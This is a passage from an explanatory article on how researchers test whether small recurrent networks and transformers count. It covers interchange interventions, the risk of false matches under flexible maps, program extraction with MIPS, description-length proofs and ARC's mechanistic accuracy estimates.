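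Larger GRUs also tended to have a higher IIA than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones could solve the task. Grant and colleagues suspect that two variables are more likely to occupy perpendicular directions in a larger state. If so, a small network that keeps a count might still have a low IIA because its variables' directions aren't perpendicular.

### When both phases use the same token

In another version of the task, the same token appears in both phases. For example, the network reads ccct and must then emit ccc and the end marker. The network must still match a quantity, but the results for GRUs were very different.

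Grant and colleagues tried to explain them by allowing more general maps. Instead of a rotation, they used

f(h) = X(h + b)

where X is any invertible matrix of a certain form and b is a constant vector. The swap works as before, with f in place of the rotation and its inverse at the end. Such a map can stretch the state and use directions that are not perpendicular. The table gives the mean IIA in percent.

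| Network and variable | Separate tokens, rotation | Separate tokens, linear map | Shared token, rotation | Shared token, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Up-Down count | 94.6 | 99.1 | 37.0 | 99.1 |
| GRU, Up-Down phase | 93.7 | 98.8 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| GRU, Up-Up demonstration count | 48.1 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 97.4 |
| GRU, Up-Up response count | 41.7 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 98.1 |
| LSTM, Up-Down count | 99.3 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
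| LSTM, Up-Down phase | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.0 | 99.1 |
| LSTM, Up-Up demonstration count | 54.2 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| LSTM, Up-Up response count | 53.7 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 97.0 |

With a shared token, rotations failed for both programs in the GRUs. In the LSTMs, they still worked well for Up-Down and fairly well for Up-Up. Linear maps worked for both programs in both kinds of network.

The principal components of a shared-token GRU did not match either program. The state moved along a line during the demonstration phase, as before. At the trigger, it jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved along it in the same direction. Its step size and stopping point both depended on the quantity. This may be because the same input token tends to push the state in the same direction in both phases, whereas separate tokens can easily push it in opposite directions.

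Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to imitate this picture. Their Increment-Up program counts up by one during the demonstration phase, then restarts from zero with a step size that brings it to 20 after the right number of responses. The step is 4 for a quantity of 5, and 2 for a quantity of 10. The IIA was still only 58.1% with a rotation. With linear maps, it was 89.4% for the shared-token GRU and 72.2% for one trained with separate tokens, below the Up-Down program's scores. Linear maps therefore don't make every program fit. But the program modelled on the state's visible path scored lower than one that contradicts that path, which is a good reason not to infer the algorithm from the highest score.

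### Why one network can match both programs

The Up-Down count is the difference between the two Up-Up counts. Grant and colleagues suggest this may be why linear maps work for both programs. A small example shows how a network can pass the test for a program it does not run.

Suppose a network runs the Up-Down program but also records how many responses it has emitted. Apart from the phase, its state is (c, e), where c is the count and e is the number of responses emitted. Only c affects the output. The network has no separate unit for the number of demonstration tokens, but this number always equals c + e.

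The state (c, e) is (3, 0) after ddd and (0, 1) after dtr. To test the Up-Up program, the researcher copies the demonstration count from the first run to the second, which should produce two more responses. A linear map can use c + e and e as its coordinates, with c + e as the demonstration count. Copying c + e from the first run and keeping e from the second gives c + e = 3 and e = 1, so c is 2. The network then emits two responses and passes the test.

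A rotation fails here because its second coordinate has to be perpendicular to c + e, so it must be c − e, which equals −1 in the target. Combining c + e = 3 with c − e = −1 gives c = 1, so the network emits one response too few.

However, the rotation fails only because of the scale at which the network stores its idle record. If the state is (c, 10e), the direction that gives the demonstration count is only about 6 degrees from the c axis. The same swap by rotation then leaves c at 1.98, which is close enough to 2 to produce two responses. Allowing only rotations therefore makes a false match harder to get but doesn't rule one out.

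The example depends on the idle record. If the state held only the count and the phase, dtr and ddtrr would lead to the same state. But with a demonstration count of 3 copied in, the Up-Up program emits two responses after dtr and only one after ddtrr, and no map could make the network do both from a single state. The high Up-Up scores with linear maps therefore suggest that the trained networks' states contain more than a count and a phase, but not that the networks use the extra information when they run normally.

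The Up-Down test has a different weakness, because a network that runs the Up-Up program can pass it. Suppose the state is (m, e), where m is the demonstration count and e is the response count, and the network stops when m − e is zero. Copying this difference from the run on ddd to the run on dtr produces three responses, the number expected under the Up-Down program. If the map keeps e in place, the new state is (4, 1), which the network normally reaches after ddddtr. If the map is a rotation, the new state is (2.5, −0.5). An ideal linear network would still emit three responses, but a trained network has never been in such a state and might behave differently.

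A high Up-Down score is therefore compatible with either program. For the networks with separate tokens, the main evidence for Up-Down is the large gap between the two programs under rotations, and the back-and-forth path in the plot supports it. Inferring Up-Down from this evidence requires assuming that the networks keep their variables in roughly perpendicular directions. For the GRUs with a shared token, Grant and colleagues conclude only that a researcher can recover a count and phase with a linear map and steer the output by changing them, not that the networks have these as distinct variables.

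Copying fewer coordinates restores some of the contrast between the programs. A count is a single number, but the main experiments copied at least 16 coordinates, which could hold much more. When the linear maps copied only one coordinate, the IIA in the separate-token GRUs was 94.4% for the Up-Down count, compared with 75.8% and 83.4% for the two Up-Up counts. There was no clear gap in the LSTMs. In the shared-token GRUs, the IIA for the Up-Down count fell to 68%, so the information the linear map had been copying in those networks did not fit well into one number.

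*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem. A false match needs two directions in the hidden state that the network itself does not connect. One separates the inputs by the feature the researcher is looking for, and the other steers the output. A map can connect them by reading the feature along the first direction and moving the state along the second. In the counting example, e helps reveal the demonstration count and c steers the output.

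In their own thought experiment, they take a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The new model behaves exactly like the old one. But a map that combines this neuron with the direction for grammatical number can make it look as though gender decides between "is" and "are". They also report that DAS found such features in real language models, in tasks on agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

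Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which a swap works through a direction that is inactive in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions in an intervention is not inherently wrong. This seems right if the aim is to control the network, but a connection that exists only in the researcher's map gives a false answer about which of two counting programs the network runs.

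### Maps without any restriction

Some networks, such as the smallest GRUs of Csordás and colleagues, do not store their variables linearly, so a test restricted to linear maps can miss them. Nonlinear maps could find these variables, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is almost uninformative without any restriction on the map.

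Their theorem is that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, provided that the map can be any invertible function and that these five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different hidden states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, there are hidden states that produce each possible output.
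4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

"Matches" here means that every swap of values that real inputs produce has the effect the algorithm predicts, which is an IIA of 100%.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Every input leaves a different hidden state, so the state determines the input, which in turn determines the value of any variable in the algorithm. The map can put that value in one coordinate and the rest of the information about the input in the others. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no real input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any hidden state, so we can choose one that makes the network give the required answer. If the combination does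 come from a real input, the network must already give the right answer, which is why the theorem needs the last assumption.

Such a map could make almost any correct program fit a counting network, even a table with one unrelated entry per string. The counting would happen inside the map, and the network would contribute little more than a distinct state for each string and a way to produce each output.

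An ideal counter does not meet the second assumption, because aba and aab leave it in the same state. The theorem therefore does not cover networks that keep only the count. But in a trained network, the two states will usually differ slightly. Any difference is enough in principle, because the theorem allows arbitrarily complicated maps, although rounding on a real computer can remove very small differences.

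Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and outputs true if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and compares the results. Its IIA fell sharply in the third layer when the maps were rotations, but was nearly perfect in all three layers when they were nonlinear. The apparent difference between the layers therefore depended on the choice of map. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex map achieved an IIA of more than 80%.

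They also used language models of the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map worked almost perfectly throughout training, but the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

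Sutter and colleagues find this last result suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could find it from a finite sample or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, the IIA was low. In the task with four vectors, one algorithm did not fit in practice. It copies the first vector and does the rest in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear map still being too small.

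In a counting experiment, unseen counts would take the place of unseen names. A researcher could train the map on swaps between counts up to 12 and test it on counts from 13 to 20. A map that acts as a lookup table would have no entries for these counts, but one that has found a direction along which the state rises with the count should still work. As with clusters and probes, an untrained network would provide a baseline.

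A more philosophical reply makes the restriction part of the definition of implementation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a system implements a computation only relative to a class of permitted translations between its variables and those of the computation. The choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised the same worry, arguing that on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement almost any computation.

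The same paper considers what else it takes for part of a system to represent something. The part has to carry the information, the system has to use it, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. The last condition helps explain counting errors. Suppose an LSTM's count drifts on a long string and it accepts one b too many. If its state represents a count, the simple explanation is that the count is wrong. A sufficiently flexible map could instead fit a more complicated program in which accepting the extra b is correct. That program would match the network more closely, but the drift would no longer be an error under it.

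None of this gives a general rule for choosing the map. A nonlinear map is easier to justify if its form comes from the network's mechanism, as with the peeling probe of Csordás and colleagues, because it then has only a few adjustable scales and can't store an answer for every input.

### Decoding and use in other architectures

Copying the complete hidden state always transfers the behaviour in a recurrent network, but it may not in a transformer, because later steps can also use the earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues used this difference to test whether two-layer transformers carry a running count in the matching task. During the response phase, they replaced the state after the first layer at the latest position with the corresponding state from another run. In 96.4% of trials, the transformer continued as it would have without the replacement, so it evidently did not rely on that state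 for a count.

These transformers seem to recompute the count at every step, with each demonstration token contributing +1 and each response token −1. Grant and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer without position information by changing its attention calculation, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. Adding the contribution of one more response token should make the transformer stop one step earlier, and adding that of one more demonstration token should make it stop one step later. The interventions moved the stopping point as predicted in every case. Grant and colleagues also prove, for a simplified transformer, that carrying a running state through t steps requires at least t layers, because each layer can pass the state on by only one step.

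Huang and Chang's study of vision transformers that count objects in images shows that how well a probe can read the count from a state does not always indicate whether the network uses that state. In the middle layers, swapping the states at the objects' positions between images strongly affected the answer, even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from those positions accurately, but swapping the states had almost no effect. The network gives its answer from a separate summary position, so changes to the objects' states in the final layers probably come too late to influence it.

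Experiments on language models in 2026 found a similar gap within a single state. Transplanting the full final-layer state from one run to another transferred the answer, but transplanting only the state's linear count coordinate did not. The first result is almost guaranteed, since a language model computes its next word from that state. The second is more informative because the coordinate predicts the count well. The model may choose between number words using other directions that vary with the count. A probe would then find the coordinate but not what determines the answer.

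## Turning the reading into a complete account of the network

Even a successful intervention doesn't show how the weights produce the count. To justify the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm, a researcher could rewrite the network as a program, prove from the weights that it solves the task, or calculate from the weights how often it will be right. Researchers have tried all three on small recurrent networks.

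### From hidden states to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the first approach. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a recurrent network on examples of a task and then converts the network into Python code.

The method first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It trains networks of increasing size, with five random starts for each size, until one gets every answer in a test batch right, then searches for the smallest size that still works. One hidden unit was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks, and the hardest task needed 81.

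The weights of such a network usually look random, because the same hidden state can be written in many coordinate systems. If the state update is linear and A is any invertible matrix, the network's outputs stay the same under the replacement

h → A h, W → A W A⁻¹, U → A U, b → A b, V → V A⁻¹

MIPS chooses A so that the hidden units interact with each other as little as possible and the input feeds into few of them. It then rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

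Next, MIPS runs the network on the training data and looks for a grid in the hidden states. In one dimension, it looks for the largest step that divides all the gaps between states. In Michaud and colleagues' example, the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states are 0.2 + 1.5k for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the value for k = 3 didn't occur in the sample. Clustering fails on an exact accumulator because its states are evenly spaced, but this step handles it easily. If the states instead form two, four or eight clusters, MIPS treats them as one, two or three bits. It tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

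Once every state has a whole-number label, the state update and the readout are tables of whole numbers. MIPS fits a linear formula to each table and rounds the coefficients. If a table isn't linear, MIPS tries all expressions of up to six symbols. Finally, it puts the formulas into a loop that reads one input at a time.

One of the tasks was to output the running total of a list of numbers, which amounts to counting the ones if the list contains only zeros and ones. The search found a linear network with a single hidden unit, and MIPS turned it into a program with one variable, a, which starts at 884. For each input x, the program does the following:

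a ← a − x, then output 884 − a

On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the variable a takes the values 883, 883, 882 and 881, and the outputs are 1, 1, 2 and 3. The program counts down from 884 because a grid does not determine which way to number its points or where to put zero. The number 884 may be the largest total in the sample. Replacing a with c = 884 − a gives an ordinary counter that starts at 0.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. In January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the 62 from examples alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Among the counting tasks, MIPS solved the running total, the parity of the ones, the parity of the zeros and the running total modulo 3. It failed on the running total modulo 4 to 8, the number of even numbers so far, balanced brackets, and the most frequent number so far. It also failed on the parity of the list's length, even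 though the search had found a linear network with one hidden unit for that task.

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorts the grid, so a few states get the wrong whole number and no formula fits the table exactly. Other networks store information in continuous variables, although the method assumes discrete states. They attribute the failures on the task of finding the most frequent number to this second problem. Many attempts failed only narrowly, so a failure to extract a program is weak evidence about whether the network counts.

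### Does the program describe the network?

MIPS counts as solving a task if its program gives the right answers, but a program can do that without resembling the network. The code from GPT-4 Turbo is an example, since the model had no access to the network.

MIPS more plausibly describes the mechanism, because it derives its variables from the hidden states and its formulas from how those states change. When the states form a grid, the translation into whole numbers is linear apart from a constant, so unlike an unrestricted map, it can't act as a lookup table. A researcher could check further by intervening in the running-total network, moving the state from the grid point for a = 880 to the one for a = 870 and seeing whether the output rises by ten.

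Even so, one network can yield several programs. Michaud and colleagues show two programs that MIPS generated from a network trained to add the last five numbers. The one generated without the simplification step has five variables and update formulas full of constants such as 480 and 190. The simplified program stores the last five numbers, shifts them by one place at each step, and adds them. Both describe the same network in different coordinates, and the simplified program's only advantage is that it is easier to read. A change of coordinates can also make two different counting programs fit one network, as in the matching task of Grant and colleagues.

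Rounding is a more serious problem for claims about counting. Suppose a network computes the number of a's by rounding the state of a leaky accumulator, like the earlier one but with a recurrent weight of 0.995 instead of 0.9. The network is right on every string of ten symbols. But its weight is within 0.01 of 1, so the simplification step would round it to 1, and the resulting program would be an exact counter. After 100 a's, the program outputs 100 and the network outputs 79. The program is a bad description of the network because it counts correctly on strings where the network fails.

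The same gap affects proofs about the extracted code. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), presents formal verification as a main reason for converting networks into programs. The researchers translated their program for binary addition into Dafny, a programming language with an automated theorem prover, and proved that it adds ten-bit numbers correctly. The theorem holds for the network only if the network and the program agree on all such inputs. There are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so it would be easy to run the network on all of them, but it is impossible to check a counter with no upper limit this way.

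### Proving that a network counts

A proof about the network itself avoids this problem, but the network has to be simple enough to allow one. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained such networks by changing what training optimises. They minimised

|G| + |D:G|

Here |G| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:G| is the number of bits needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. |G| is high for a large network that memorises the data, and |D:G| is high for a tiny network that predicts badly.

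The encoding uses fewer bits for weights that are simpler fractions. A weight of 1 takes 5 bits and a weight of 99/100 takes 31. A linear counter needs a recurrent weight of exactly 1, which is therefore among the shortest to encode.

Gradient descent cannot add or remove units, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. For 25,000 generations, it randomly changed the units, connections and weights in a population of 125,000 networks and kept the networks with lower description lengths.

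For a^n b^n, the networks trained on 500 strings with n up to 22 and had to predict the next symbol or the end of the string. The best network had a single hidden unit, whose value went up by one on each a and down by one on each b. The table shows this for aabb.

| Symbol read | Counter | Score for a | Score for b | Score for the end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
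| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a (70%) or b (30%) |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | end |

To get probabilities, the network replaces negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total. The score for the end never changes, and it is the highest only when the other two are zero or less.

The proof is the same table for a general n. The counter is k after the k-th a and n − k after the k-th b, and the scores depend only on the latest symbol and on whether the counter is zero. The rows therefore cover every position in every string of the language. Lan and colleagues conclude that the predicted probabilities are always within one in a million of the correct ones. The network always gives some probability to the string ending too early, because the score for the end is never zero. The proof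 assumes exact arithmetic, an assumption that fails on a real computer once the count is high enough.

They proved similar theorems for other languages, and some of the networks use fewer counters than one would expect. For strings of n a's, m b's and n + m c's, the network uses one counter instead of two. It changes the counter by the same amount on each a or b and reverses the change on each c. The network for a^n b^n c^n uses two counters instead of three.

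A proof can also reveal an error that barely affects test scores. In the experiment's bracket language, the next symbol is an opening bracket with probability 0.3, however many brackets are already open. The trained network never predicts a closing bracket when no bracket is open, and never predicts the end of the string while one is, at any depth. But the probability it assigns to another opening bracket falls as the depth rises, to about 0.11 with ten brackets open. Strings so rarely reach such depths that the network's average score on test strings was still almost optimal.

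The search did not always find a correct network. For a^n b^n c^n d^n, the best network was 99.9% accurate, and there is no theorem for it. The networks found for the language with two kinds of brackets also made errors. Lan and colleagues had built a correct network for that language by hand, with a description length of 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network the algorithm found. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search did not find it.

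It is less clear how much these proofs show about ordinary networks, because Lan and colleagues selected their networks for simplicity. When they ran the same search on a^n b^n but optimised only the fit to the data, they got a network with 126 hidden units and 299 connections, whereas the one with the lowest description length had one hidden unit and seven connections. The usual penalties on large weights gave networks with six hidden units, which also predicted the test strings less well.

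Later work found the same difference in LSTMs. According to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), LSTMs trained on a^n b^n with the usual regularization penalties did not learn the correct grammar, even though suitable weights existed. Of the objectives compared, only description length had the correct solution as a minimum. We therefore can't expect ordinary training to produce networks for which a theorem about all lengths is true.

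We can still prove a weaker theorem about an imperfect counter. In the unit with a recurrent weight of 0.995, the error for any given length is largest when the string consists only of a's. After 14 a's the state is 13.55, which rounds to 14, but after 15 it is 14.49, which rounds to 14 instead of 15. This proves that the network is right on every string of up to 14 symbols and wrong on the string of 15 a's.

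### Predicting accuracy from the weights

Most trained networks are too irregular to describe with a short program or a tidy proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a standard that also applies to networks that are often wrong. Under this standard, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, rather than by running it on random inputs and counting the errors. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

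A mechanistic estimate can be useless, like guessing 10% accuracy because there are ten possible answers. ARC therefore compares the estimate's error with the error of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For example, if a network is 95.3% accurate, an estimate from 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation should be at least as close. Since an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

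ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, because a random weight would pass half the time. Checking that two numbers agree to one part in 2^11 adds 11 bits. The explanation counts as a full understanding if its total, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

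The networks that ARC has studied most read a list of random numbers and output the position of the second-largest, a task that does not involve counting. They are plain ReLU networks without biases, so their weights are the only parameters.

The smallest has two hidden units, reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which shows how it works. Starting from u = v = 0, each number x updates the two units by

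u' = ReLU(−u + v + x), and v' = ReLU(u − v − x)

The network picks the first position if u is larger at the end, and the second if v is larger. With the inputs 3 and 1, the state goes from (3, 0) to (0, 2), so the answer is the second position, which holds the smaller number. With 1 and 3, the state goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and the answer is the first.

The trained version is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. It decides using a linear formula in the two inputs, with coefficients that depend on which units are active. ARC checked each case and found that the network could go wrong only where two coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2^11. This predicts an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2^11, or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation is about 40 bits long, which plausibly matches the amount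 of optimisation needed to make the coefficients so nearly equal.

The next network has four hidden units and 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. It already has too many cases for ARC to consider checking every one an explanation, but approximate symmetries reduce the number. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling. This is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

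ARC has not managed to do the same for a network with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC looked for meaningful units instead. One unit approximately holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Others combine to give the largest number when one particular entry is left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build, by hand, a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate.

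However, the explanation covers only five of the trained network's 16 units, and most of the others have dense connections. It also does not account for the errors in its approximations, so it does not yield an estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC has set this as an open challenge and says matching random sampling here would be a major research breakthrough.

Several readers took up the challenge in the online discussion. One found that the activity of four units closely followed a linear combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. A second reader set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network became 100% accurate, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the other eight numbers. This reader also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, with the angle indicating the position. A smaller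 shift distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from those where it comes second.

A reply in the discussion asked whether this reading could yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deriving the observed correlations from the weights. The reader then showed that, given which units are active at each step, the whole computation reduces to a few linear operations. This describes the mechanism in much more detail, but it takes the pattern of active units as given and does not predict how often the network is right.

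### Applying the three standards to a counter

ARC's test would be easy to pass for the single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.995. Suppose the strings have 20 symbols, each equally likely to be a or b. The network is right if its state falls short of the true count by less than 0.5. The weight determines the shortfall's mean, 0.461, and standard deviation, 0.120. If the shortfall is roughly normally distributed, the accuracy is about 63%. This estimate requires only two sums of 20 terms and is within a percentage point of the true accuracy, whereas an estimate from 100 sampled strings would typically be off by about five points.

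However, the estimate depends on the chosen strings. For strings of up to 14 symbols it should be 100%, as it would be for an exact counter. At length 15 the network is wrong on only six of the 32,768 possible strings, so a test on 1,000 random ones would probably find no errors. A useful estimate at this length has to be accurate for very rare failures, and estimating these is one of the applications ARC has in mind.

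An estimate can also be accurate without identifying an algorithm. The calculation for the small second-largest network went case by case, and a similar calculation could predict the accuracy of a network that stores a separate answer for each count. To support the claim that a network counts, the estimate would have to use the fact that each a adds nearly the same amount to the state, and remain accurate on strings longer than those in training.

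To be a complete account, an extracted program would have to reproduce the network's wrong answers on long strings. A program that multiplies its variable by 0.995 before each step does this, but its code is less attractive, and the rounded version is better for someone who wants a reliable counter.

A proof is the hardest to produce because it has to cover every string, either up to a stated length or of any length. It can show exactly where a counter first fails, which neither a program tested on samples nor an average accuracy can guarantee. Such a proof takes a few lines for a single linear unit, but for a trained network with 16 interacting ReLU units, even estimating the average accuracy as well as sampling does is still an open problem.
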